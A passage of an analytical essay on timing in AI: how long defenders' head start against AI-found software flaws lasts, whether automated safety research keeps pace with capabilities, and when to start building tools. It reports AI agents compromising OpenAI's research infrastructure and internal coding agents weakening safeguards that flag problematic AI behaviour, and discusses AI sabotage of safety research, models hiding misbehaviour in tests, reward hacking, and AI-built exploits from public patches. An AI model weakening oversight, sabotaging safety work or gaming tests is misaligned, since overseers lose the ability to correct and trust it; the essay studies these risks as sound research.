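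Epoch's figure of six to seven months also casts doubt on the end date. Counting back that far from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore have been somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview, and the buffer for the most difficult attacks may have lasted beyond August. The buffer for easier attacks had already ended. A security consultant told Axios that by June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

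### Which repairs could arrive in time?

A repair has to reach the machines that need it before the buffer ends. Anthropic put the average time to repair a serious flaw at two weeks. That is probably too low, because an average taken in May could include only flaws already repaired. Companies then have to install the repair. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that the median company took 43 days to patch critical bugs in 2025, up from 32 the year before.

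The table counts back from 28 August, two weeks after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It assumes that a flaw takes 14 days to repair and that the repair takes 43 days to install. For a flaw in an open-source project, it adds 30 days for checking and reporting.

| Who has to act | Time needed | Latest discovery date |
|---|---|---|
| An online service repairing its own servers | 14 days | 14 August |
| A software company, then its business customers | 57 days | 2 July |
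| Checkers, open-source maintainers, then companies that use the code | 87 days | 2 June |

In the last two rows, half of the companies would still be unprotected on 28 August. So the 150 organisations that joined on 2 June could protect their own servers in time, but if they found a flaw in an open-source component, the process of fixing it and getting the fix to users had to start that same day.

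Early access was most useful for systems whose owner can find bugs, fix them and install the fixes without asking anyone else. Cloud services fit this description, and browsers that update themselves nearly do. Cloudflare, a cloud service that carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

Early access was least useful for equipment that people rarely update. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that could let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed the library, but each device maker still has to put the new version into its product and get it to the owner. Hospitals and factories can't easily stop their machines for an update, so extra login checks and tighter network settings may protect them more over five months than finding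 any number of new flaws.

Most attacks use flaws that are already public but that the victim hasn't patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). So helping hospitals install updates two weeks sooner might prevent more attacks than finding new flaws two weeks sooner, and it wouldn't require a better model.

Disclosure rules also used up part of the buffer. By custom, the finder of a flaw gives the maintainer 90 days before publishing it, which is more than half of the launch partners' head start. For serious flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will aim to publish after 30 days, or once a repair is out if that comes sooner, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. It will usually wait 30 days after a repair before giving full technical details. The shorter deadline suits a shorter buffer,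 but it gives the overloaded maintainers who asked for fewer reports less time for each one.

### A published repair can help an attacker

Each repair starts another race, which lasts days instead of months. Open-source projects often publish a repair in their code before users receive the update, and the repair can reveal the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, for Epoch) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use published repairs to build attacks. It produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each, excluding the cost of setting up the experiment. All its attempts on Google's Chrome failed, but the researchers don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better models.

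Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. Suppose developers publish repairs at random times during the week and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw a repair reveals. Users are then exposed to five out of every seven flaws before the update arrives, and to more if repairs also wait for testing. A programme like Glasswing therefore creates some risk, because producing more repairs gives attackers more clues to use before users get the updates, unless delivery also speeds up.

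Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security repairs private until they are ready to ship and moving them out of testing faster. They don't say whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall. Defenders can also use such models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. A critic quoted in the article replies that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, can't change their tactics in a week.

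### Can defenders keep getting a head start?

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, written before Glasswing, Pilz, Heim and Brown gave a general argument for expecting such head starts. As chips and algorithms improve, any given budget for training computation buys better performance. A fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it, which they call the access effect. But the same improvement also gives the biggest spender a better model, which they call the performance effect.

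By the time a small developer can match the leading developer's old model, the leader should have a stronger one. Dangerous skills will then usually appear first in the most expensive models, and the owners can use those models to prepare defences. Events in 2026 have fit this pattern so far. By October, when anyone could download GLM-5.3, Anthropic was offering vetted security professionals a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

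The argument has limits, most of which Pilz, Heim and Brown discuss themselves. If a developer publishes its model's weights, or a thief steals them, other people can skip the cost of training. The argument also depends on the leading developer sharing its model with the right defenders in time.

A better model may also stop being much of an advantage. If an open-weight model can already find every serious flaw in a program, a stronger one can't find any more. Leaders could still run more copies and finish sooner, but the outcome would then depend mostly on how fast people fix the flaws and how fast organizations such as hospitals install the updates.

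New software is a more hopeful case because its developers can check the code with the best model they have before any attacker sees the finished product. This gives them a head start with every release. Some Glasswing partners already do this. If the practice spreads, the adaptation buffer will matter mainly for the large amount of old code.

### What would have happened without Glasswing?

Discoveries of software flaws rose sharply after April, but the rise doesn't show how much early access contributed. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that were publicly disclosed by 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. The count for June was more than 3.5 times that of any month before the Mythos announcement. Better models almost certainly explain part of this, but the publicity also led more people to look for flaws, and OpenAI was running a similar programme called Daybreak.

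Other people would have found some of the same flaws anyway. By November, Anthropic's ledger listed about 1,650 findings as duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. If so, finding those flaws early brought no lasting benefit.

The number of attacks is even harder to interpret. VulnCheck identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had found, and attackers had exploited only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, and nobody can tell which explanation is right by looking only at these flaws.

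Anthropic chose organisations for their importance when it expanded the programme, so any difference between those that joined in April and those that joined in June might have existed before they joined. If it had drawn lots to decide which joined in each month, researchers could have compared break-ins at the two groups over the following year.

Researchers could still partly test this by running GLM-5.3 on the April versions of the open-source programs and counting how many of the repaired flaws it finds. Suppose maintainers had repaired 400 flaws by the end of August and GLM-5.3 can find 100 of them. If users had installed the repairs for 50 of those 100, and other people would have repaired 20 of the 50 in time anyway, the head start protected users from 30 flaws that an attacker with GLM-5.3 could have found. Researchers still wouldn't know how many of those 30 an attacker would have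 used.

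## Can automated safety research keep pace with automated capabilities research?

Automated safety research can probably keep pace where an experiment gives a clear answer, for example when researchers measure how often a model deceives its users. It may fall behind where people have to judge an argument about systems that don't exist yet. A delay of a few months in automating safety research could matter more than the same delay with most other tools, because capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more able) is speeding up.

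People make larger claims for automated safety research than for AI forecasting or negotiation. A forecasting tool helps people respond to AI, while an automated safety researcher could help make the AI itself safe, and each safe system could then work on the next one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) gives this as one reason to build an automated AI researcher. But OpenAI also wrote that it "cannot assume" that safety will keep pace.

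### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described the problem as a race between two feedback loops in his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help researchers build more capable systems, which then do the same work better. In the safety loop, people do safety work with AI systems they can already use safely. The results let them safely use more capable systems, which can do more safety work.

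Carlsmith's safety loop includes research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend, as well as estimating how dangerous a system is and holding back development when necessary. A forecasting tool could help estimate the danger, and a negotiation tool could help rival developers agree to slow down. The safety loop can therefore succeed either by keeping up with the capabilities loop or by restraining it. However, restraint also stops the AI systems doing the safety research from improving.

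The *sweet spot* is a range of capability in which AI systems could help greatly with safety but could not disempower humanity, given the defences people have in place. Carlsmith thinks that if developers can pause only for a limited time, this range may be the best place to do it. A pause there gives more time to very productive AI researchers as well as human ones, while an earlier pause of the same length mostly gives time to humans.

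Carlsmith isn't sure that people will get to use a sweet spot. AI systems might become dangerous as soon as they become useful enough, or progress might be so fast that the sweet spot lasts only weeks. Developers might also fail to get the systems to do the useful work. He also grants that people have good reason to distrust a company that races ahead and promises to slow down when danger is close. Earlier restraint might make later restraint easier, since governments and companies would have practised it.

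OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that staying in such a range would be hard. After discovering in July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Until early August, most of the computation still used for reinforcement learning on its Astra models went to testing safety and security improvements. OpenAI then restricted work on Astra further. Over the following week, researchers used much less computation on Astra, but increased use on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

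### What a four-month delay costs

Suppose automation triples the pace of capabilities research in January and does the same for safety research four months later. In those four months, capabilities researchers do what would have taken 12 months at the old pace, while safety researchers do four months' work, so safety research falls eight months behind. If automation makes research ten times as fast instead, capabilities researchers do 40 months' work in that time, and safety research falls 36 months behind.

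In general, if automation multiplies the pace by *r* and reaches safety research *L* months late, the gap in months of work at the old pace is

(*r* − 1) × *L*.

Each month that automated safety research arrives earlier therefore shortens the gap by *r* − 1 months, which is two months if research has become three times as fast and nine if it has become ten times as fast. So a speedup too short to matter much for a forecasting tool could matter a good deal here.

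After the four months, both kinds of research run at the higher pace and the gap stops growing. Closing it would require a fairly short pause in capabilities research. At triple speed, safety researchers can do the missing eight months of work in 2.7 months, and at ten times the speed they can do the missing 36 months of work in 3.6. Without automation they would need the full eight or 36 months, which is a reason to pause in the sweet spot instead of before it.

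The harm from the gap depends on how much safety work is needed. Suppose that, at the old pace, a dangerous level of capability is 30 months away and making it safe will take 20 months of work. Without automation, safety researchers finish ten months early. Now suppose automation triples both paces, but again reaches safety research four months late. Capabilities researchers then reach the dangerous level after ten months. By that time, safety researchers have worked four months at the old pace and six at triple speed, which equals 22 months of work at the old pace, just over the 20 needed.

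If the task needs 25 months of work, the 22 months done in time fall three months short. Automating safety research two months earlier would raise the total to 26, which is enough. But if capabilities research becomes ten times as fast, it reaches the dangerous level after three months, before safety research has been automated. Safety research would then have to be automated within about five weeks for even a 20-month task to be finished in time.

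The calculation leaves out several things. The two fields share many methods, so an agent that can set up a training run may speed up both from the same day, making the delay for that part of the work close to zero. Some safety work also helps capabilities, which would shorten the time left. Automation arrives task by task. It may also permanently speed up one field more than the other. If it triples the speed of capabilities research but only doubles that of safety research, the gap keeps growing after the first four months and reaches 16 months by the end of the year.

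In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, John Wentworth objected that developers differ both in their level of capability and in the level they can handle safely, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. If one careful company can safely handle its own level of capability but a rival can't, the danger remains unless the rival adopts the careful company's methods.

### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

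METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives the best outside estimate for capabilities. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

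The figure depends on the choice of benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

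The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. At 1.9 times the old pace, a four-month delay would put safety research 3.6 months behind. That lag is much smaller than in the examples above, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

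METR's estimate concerns capabilities, so it can't show whether safety research is speeding up as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without human help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

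The differences between kinds of task were even larger. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code that runs finished models. Safety research involves both tasks too. For example, a team studying deception needs someone to watch its training runs, so it also benefits from agents that do this well.

How much each field speeds up therefore depends on its mix of tasks. Suppose agents can do three quarters of the work in capabilities research and half the work in safety research, and do it almost instantly. That leaves people a quarter of the work in capabilities research and half in safety research, so capabilities research becomes four times as fast and safety research only twice as fast. OpenAI expects that across AI research generally, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more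 and more of researchers' time.

Choosing what to study still seems to be one of those tasks. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's interviewees criticised the agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, though, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), an October study of agents that design benchmarks, also found that people were still pivotal in forming ideas. If good ideas are in short supply, that limits both safety and capabilities research, but the shortage may ease first in capabilities research, where a team can quickly test which ideas work.

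OpenAI has also moved staff into safety research. By its own count, contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracks. It links the rise to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of the July security incident. The increase is therefore better evidence that OpenAI changed its priorities than that agents are taking over safety work.

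### AI systems that did alignment research

Two experiments in 2026 tested more directly whether AI agents can do alignment research. The first, which Anthropic published in April, concerned a problem people may face with systems more capable than themselves. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and researchers look for training methods that help the student outperform its teacher. There is a gap between the teacher's score and the score the student could reach with perfect teaching, and researchers measure success as the share of that gap the student closes. If the teacher scores 60, the student could reach 80, and it actually reaches 75, the result is 0.75.

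*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compares human researchers with AI agents on the same research problem. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and scored 0.97. Each copy had a workspace, a deliberately vague starting direction and access to a server that scored its attempts, and the copies shared findings on a forum.

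The agents' work cost about $18,000, including model training. If the two people worked eight-hour days, their work took 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the NanoGPT contest. So the agents recovered far more of the gap in less time, for roughly the same money.

The technology site The Decoder reported that the improvement vanished in production. The agents had worked with small models, the larger of which had about 4 billion parameters, and could check every idea against the same score. They may well have found methods that suited only those models and that test. For safety research to keep pace, its results have to work on the models that companies release.

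*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) came closer to that. Its agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known failures one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and complying with prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. An agent had to find extra training that reduced the failure without making the model less capable. For deception, the best method beat ideas from experienced researchers.

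In an early trial within the same study, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model's alignment scores came close to those of the released model. Published alignment training for open-weight models has used hundreds or thousands of times as many examples. However, the scores cover only the ten failures the agents were trying to fix, so a model could do well on all ten and still have a problem that nobody has described yet.

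Together, the two experiments are good evidence that agents can automate some safety research at about the same time as capabilities research. They are weaker evidence about the rest of safety research, because in both, people had already chosen the problem and built a way to score the answers.

### Why safety work is harder to check

In a second essay of 2025, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith compares three kinds of work. In "number-go-up" tasks, researchers try to improve a score, for example on a programming test. In ordinary science, they use experiments to test claims, such as the claim that a new kind of training makes a model more honest. In conceptual work, they mostly have to evaluate arguments by thinking about them, such as the argument that a model which behaves well in tests will still do so when it is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly.

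Checking an agent's work matters because developers improve the agent by finding out when it has done well. They can train it on the results of the checks, or at least notice its mistakes and change their approach. If the checks are poor, the agent may learn to cheat them, or reviewers may not know how to judge its work. Progress in much capabilities research can be measured by a score. This is also true of some safety research, but a model may hide its misbehaviour during a safety test, so the score can be misleading in a way that a programming score usually can't.

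When people judge one another's safety research, they usually have some reason to believe that their colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer. They may lack that reason with an AI, and then they have to rely more on the work itself. Carlsmith adds that safety researchers disagree about which existing work is any good, so even careful human review may do little to settle whether an AI's research is good.

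Having agents review other agents doesn't solve this yet. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes a test called HackBench, in which research agents try to find reward hacks, places where an AI got a high score by cheating. Current agents were not good enough at this.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. Researchers can't directly measure how an advanced system will behave in new situations, so they gather indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or signals inside the network, and judge how much it reveals. AI agents would produce far more of this evidence than people could, and mistakes in it might be connected in ways that are hard to see.

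Suppose three studies find a system safe, and each has a 10% chance of missing a real problem. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But if the same model ran all three and has one blind spot, the chance could be as high as 10%. A company that relied on the first figure would then underestimate the risk by a factor of up to 100. More studies by the same model wouldn't help much.

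Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to make the conceptual work easier to check. Agents could run thousands of experiments on how models generalise from their training, how to interpret what happens inside a network, or whether an AI critic helps people find errors planted in a proof. People would then have better ways to judge an agent's arguments, and more evidence about whether the agent was trying to be helpful.

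He also points out that poor checking slows the automation of capabilities research and other sciences, so companies have commercial reasons to improve checking. He doesn't rely on this, because the improvements might come too late and because an undetected mistake in safety research could do much more harm than one in those fields.

In the 2026 experiments, agents did useful experimental work, which supports the first step of Carlsmith's plan. The second step is still mostly a hope. If conceptual work turns out to be essential and agents become able to do it a year late, that delay will matter more than a short delay in the experimental work. At triple speed, a 12-month delay leaves conceptual safety research 24 months behind.

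### Does the safety loop exist at all?

Some critics think that plans to have AI solve alignment assume that someone has already solved it. Carlsmith quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that people first need to achieve alignment "to safely and effectively leverage AIs". If they are right, people have to make the essential progress themselves before the safety loop can start.

The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further, at least as of early 2024. They thought people at their present level of ability should not attempt technical alignment at all. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence instead, for instance by uploading minds to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. That would probably take a long time, so it would also require a long halt to AI development.

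Sabotage is one reason automated safety research might not keep pace. An AI system with aims of its own might do capabilities research well and safety research badly, because good safety research could stop it from achieving those aims. A system able to help greatly might also be able to seize power. If so, no level of capability would be both very useful and safe. In October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. That doesn't show that the agents had hostile aims, but agents that weaken safeguards for any reason are poor candidates for unsupervised safety work.

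Carlsmith replies that an AI researcher as good as the best human experts is much easier to make safe than a superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence on their own, they could also align this weaker system and then use its help. If they couldn't, the weaker system may be their only way to align a superintelligence. He also doubts that governments will agree to the long pause that a purely human effort would need, so he thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour now. He still regards restraint as extremely important, particularly if the problem turns out to be hard.

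In the experiments, imperfectly aligned agents produced results that researchers could check, which counts against the view that AI can't help until people solve alignment. The critics' worry about much stronger systems remains, because people might not catch those systems' mistakes or sabotage. If the critics are right, bringing automated safety research forward by a month would do little to close the gap, and slowing capabilities research would matter much more.

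### What should companies track?

The delay calculation depends on how much automation has sped up each kind of research and how far one is behind the other, and outsiders don't have either number. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) pointed out that it was unclear whether safety teams and other teams gain equally from AI, and recommended that companies track each group's gains separately. The easiest ways are to test AI systems on both kinds of research task and to ask staff in both kinds of team how much faster AI makes them. Randomised trials, in which some researchers work with AI and others without it, would provide better evidence but take much more effort.

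A company could, for example, give its agents 100 real tasks from safety teams and 100 from capabilities teams every month, matched by how long they would take a person. If the agents first finish half of the capabilities tasks in March and half of the safety tasks in July, automated safety research is about four months behind. People would also need to check a sample of the safety results closely, because agents may appear to succeed more often on tasks where mistakes are hard to spot.

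Chan and colleagues also want companies to record how researchers divide their time, how often AI systems subvert their instructions or safeguards, and how many errors got past human reviewers. A safety team that produces three times as many results but can properly review no more than before has not become three times as fast.

Some companies have begun to publish related figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers what share of the company's research AI leads, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. To show whether safety is keeping pace, Anthropic would have to report separate percentages for safety and capabilities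 research, along with the computing power each receives.

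## Which work on a tool should start now, and which can wait?

Work that AI can't speed up much, such as getting official approval, collecting laboratory data or earning users' trust, should usually start now. Work that AI will soon do several times faster can often wait. A team that waits may even finish sooner, but only if starting now would mean using today's AI for the whole job.

### When does waiting finish a job sooner?

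Suppose a job takes 24 months with today's AI, and the speed of AI doubles every six months. Suppose also that the team has to choose its AI at the start and keep it to the end. If the team waits t months before starting, it works 2^(t/6) times as fast and finishes after

t + 24 × 2^(−t/6) months.

A team that starts at once finishes in 24 months. If it waits six months, the job takes 12 months and ends in month 18. If it waits a year, the job takes six months and also ends in month 18. The best wait lies between these two, at the point where one more month of waiting would shorten the job by exactly one month. There the derivative of the formula is zero, so

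2^(t/6) = 24 × ln(2)/6 = 2.77,

which gives a wait of 8.8 months. The job then takes 24/2.77, or 8.7 months, and the team finishes after 17.5.

Now suppose the team can switch to better AI as it arrives. In T months it does as much as today's AI would do in

(6/ln(2)) × (2^(T/6) − 1) months.

This reaches 24 when T is 11.5.

| Plan | Finish (months from now) | Months of work |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, keep the same AI | 24.0 | 24.0 |
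| Wait 8.8 months, then keep the same AI | 17.5 | 8.7 |
| Start now, upgrade throughout | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Wait 8.8 months, then upgrade throughout | 14.8 | 6.0 |

Waiting therefore gets a tool finished sooner only when early choices would be hard to change later. A company that trains its own model from scratch, as Bloomberg did in 2023, is tied to its early choices much more than a team whose scaffold accepts any new model.

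A team that can upgrade may still prefer to wait, because waiting cuts its work from 11.5 months to 6 and delays the finish by only 3.3 months. Waiting is worthwhile if the staff have other useful work and nobody urgently needs the tool during those 3.3 months.

If the team starts such a job a month late but upgrades its AI throughout, it also finishes only about eight days late, because it makes up the lost work later with much faster AI. But suppose a regulator needs 12 months to approve the tool, however good AI gets, and nothing else takes as long. Applying a month late then delays the tool by a full month. A small team should therefore begin with the steps that AI won't shorten.

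Some people in AI safety conclude that most of the important work will happen at "crunch time", when AI can do much of it. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests that people who say this may lack ideas for what to do now, but acknowledges some logic in the reasoning. In the example above, the team that upgrades does half of its work in the last four months, which is possible only if data and permissions are ready by then.

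### Faster computers and faster spacecraft

The argument is older than modern AI. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, considered an astronomer with a fixed budget who has to buy a computer and then run a long calculation on it. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. The astronomer should then start at once if the calculation would take less than 26 months. If it would take 41 months, the astronomer can take a year off, buy a better computer and still finish about three months earlier. (A footnote says that the paper took two days to write.)

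The 26-month threshold is the doubling time divided by ln(2). If AI doubles in speed every six months, the threshold is 8.7 months, so a team should start any job shorter than that immediately, even if it can't upgrade.

Space travel has the same problem, and a crew can't easily change engines on the way. In a 1944 story by van Vogt, travellers take 500 years to reach Alpha Centauri and find that people who left later have already settled there. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, extended a calculation Kennedy published in 2006. From steam locomotives to the Voyager 1 probe, top speeds doubled about every 15 years. If that continued, travellers facing a journey that takes 100 years today would arrive soonest by waiting 33 years to leave, and would get there 55 years from now. For a journey of less than about 22 years, waiting would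 only delay their arrival.

All these calculations assume that growth continues. According to the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020), scientists before the turn of the millennium could get a computer more than twice as fast by waiting two years, but those easy gains later ended. Suppose a team waits nine months before locking in its AI, and the speed of AI doubles every 12 months instead of every six. The team finishes after 23.3 months, hardly sooner than the 24 months it would have taken by starting at once. If AI stops improving as soon as the wait begins, the team finishes after 33 months.

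### How long should a training run last?

Epoch AI has used the same reasoning to estimate how long developers will spend training one model. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagined a developer with a deadline. An early start gives more time for training, but a later start gives better chips. If the developer can't change the chips during the run, the computation it gets for each dollar is the chips' performance per dollar at the start times the length of the run. This is greatest when the run lasts

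1/g years,

where g is the yearly growth of that performance on a logarithmic scale. With g at 0.281 for chips, the best run lasts about 3.6 years. Better algorithms raise g to 0.822, which cuts the run to 1.2 years. If budgets also grow quickly, the run falls to 6.5 months. A developer that trains for much longer will lose to one that starts later with better equipment.

The effect of upgrades is clearest when algorithms don't change. If chips improve and budgets grow, but the developer has to buy everything at the start, the best run lasts 9.1 months. If the developer can add new chips as money comes in, the best length goes back to 3.6 years, because it doesn't have to wait for a larger budget before starting. In May 2026 Epoch added a case in which algorithms also improve, and the developer can add chips during a run but has to keep its original algorithms. The best run then lasts 10.2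 months.

The estimate for algorithms came from image recognition and implied that they improve about 1.7-fold per year. Later estimates for language models are mostly higher. With threefold yearly improvement, the 1.2-year limit would shrink to about 9 months, and with tenfold improvement, to less than 5 months.

### Data and tests

Forethought names four things people can work on to make a tool arrive sooner: data and ways to evaluate the tool, scaffolding and further training, computing power, and barriers outside AI. As AI in general advances, some of these become easier to work on much faster than others.

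Data that AI can produce itself, such as practice questions for a forecaster, gets cheaper as models improve. The cost of measurements and private records falls much more slowly, if at all. Forethought suggests that people keep more of their working notes and conversations for training later systems. This has to start early, because nobody can go back in 2028 to record why a mediator rejected an offer in 2026. Getting the mediator and both parties to agree to the recording also takes time.

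Deliverome Bio, whose launch IFP (2026) welcomed in May, plans to publish data on which proteins on the surface of cells could help deliver medicines to the right place. It aims for ten times as many usable targets within five years, though it's too early for results. A better chatbot could help with the analysis, but somebody still has to produce the missing data.

Tests can also keep their value while the work they check takes less effort. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely describes a case from 2026. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. He thought this would take three engineers about a year, during which they couldn't improve anything else, so the team had never attempted it.

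Then Sumner tried Anthropic's model Fable. He spent about three hours planning with it and had it translate three files as a trial. After that, 64 AI agents translated all 535,496 lines, with other agents reviewing their changes. The project took 11 days and cost $165,000 in AI use at list prices. Getting Bun's existing tests to run and pass took about five of those days.

Bun's developers saved about three years of an engineer's work by putting off the rewrite, but users had to live with the memory errors in the meantime. The old tests remained just as useful. According to Gergely, a similar project needs an extremely thorough set of tests and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. If a tool will depend on a large translation or rewrite, a team could write the tests now and leave the rewrite until later.

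### Do benchmarks steer development?

Forethought expects a good benchmark to speed up progress on the task it measures, because developers can use the score to train models automatically and may also compete for high scores. It mentions AlphaGo, which learned Go by playing against itself, but gives no measurements.

Other cases suggest that publishing a test draws work to a task. People spent two years improving a public score in the NanoGPT contest, and Google DeepMind and xAI entered ForecastBench. But the contestants might have worked on efficient training anyway, and the companies may have wanted better forecasts for their own reasons. To measure the effect of publishing a test, a funder could write tests for 20 similar tasks, publish ten of them at random, and a year later compare AI progress on those ten tasks with progress on the other ten.

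A benchmark can also steer developers towards the wrong thing. Jones (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that mathematics benchmarks usually report the percentage of correct answers, which is an ordinary average. In many real projects, one bad step ruins the result. Suppose a negotiation tool scores 95% at understanding each side, 95% at drafting terms and 10% at keeping secrets. Its ordinary average is 67%, but its harmonic mean, which gives much more weight to low scores, is 25%. Developers who compete on the harmonic mean will work on secrecy first.

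### Scaffolding and further training

Scaffolding is usually the work that can best wait, since the next general model may make much of it redundant. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposed a $100 million defensive project to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030. It advised against putting large resources into complex scaffolding, even where AI still struggled with translation, because general models would probably solve more of the problem by default.

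This advice has held up well for translation. daily.dev's summary of an IEEE Spectrum report on the plan put the limit of reliable translation at programs of about 5,000 lines, with human oversight. Bun was more than 100 times as long, and its translation cost about 31 cents a line. At that price, the AI use for 100 million lines would cost $31 million, close to the roughly $30 million the plan had set aside for everything except expert staff. However, many small open-source libraries don't have Bun's tests, so people would have to write tests or check much more of the code themselves.

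Some scaffolding takes so little work that it is worth building now. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) presents a workflow in which AI agents study a program, write down what it should do and try to prove that it does it. On three real programs, the agents produced over 1,200 computer-checked proofs and found real bugs in a drone's flight software. If a later model makes the workflow unnecessary, users will still have fixed those bugs earlier.

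*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* usefully distinguishes automating a process that people have already designed from automating research itself, including the ideas. It argues that people can automate many already-designed processes today, with direct benefits. It expresses much more doubt that present AI can do the research, but argues that people can already prepare for systems that will.

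The security company Galois describes a plan in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* to test which kinds of software verification improve with larger models alone and which need new scaffolding or training. Such testing seems a sensible first step for most tools. If two successive general models have each halved the error rate on a task without any extra work on the task, a year-long scaffolding project for it is probably a mistake.

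### Computing power

As AI does more research and development, progress on a tool will depend more on how much computing power its developers get. Forethought therefore recommends winning over AI companies and governments that could provide it. General AI progress lets each chip do more, but it doesn't give the developers of, say, a negotiation tool a larger share of the chips, because other developers want them too.

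Suppose a company doubles a tool's share of computing power, and the tool improves as if effective compute had doubled. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it doubles about every 3.6 months, so the tool stays about that far ahead of where it would have been for as long as it keeps the larger share. A scaffold's advantage, by contrast, may shrink with each new model.

A team should seek a promise of computing power early but may do well to use it late. Sevilla and colleagues note that a developer who rents chips has a strong incentive to wait until close to its deadline and then train briefly on many of them. The promise is harder to get at short notice. OpenAI moved computing power to safety work after its security incident, but few tool builders can count on a crisis to get them computing power.

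### Barriers outside AI

Obtaining permissions, building trust and training staff get easier slowly, if at all. IFP reports that American scientists wait up to 20 months for grants. A scientist who applied for a grant to build a tool with a lead of five to nine months could lose the whole lead before the money came.

Adoption can also lag far behind what AI can do. The US Census Bureau found that only 5% of American businesses used AI in early 2024, while Google announced the same year that AI was generating more than a quarter of its new code. The 5% figure is surely out of date, but other delays remain long. Companies take weeks to install even routine security updates, and replacing old code takes far longer. Google took six years to cut the share of Android vulnerabilities caused by memory errors from 76% to 24%.

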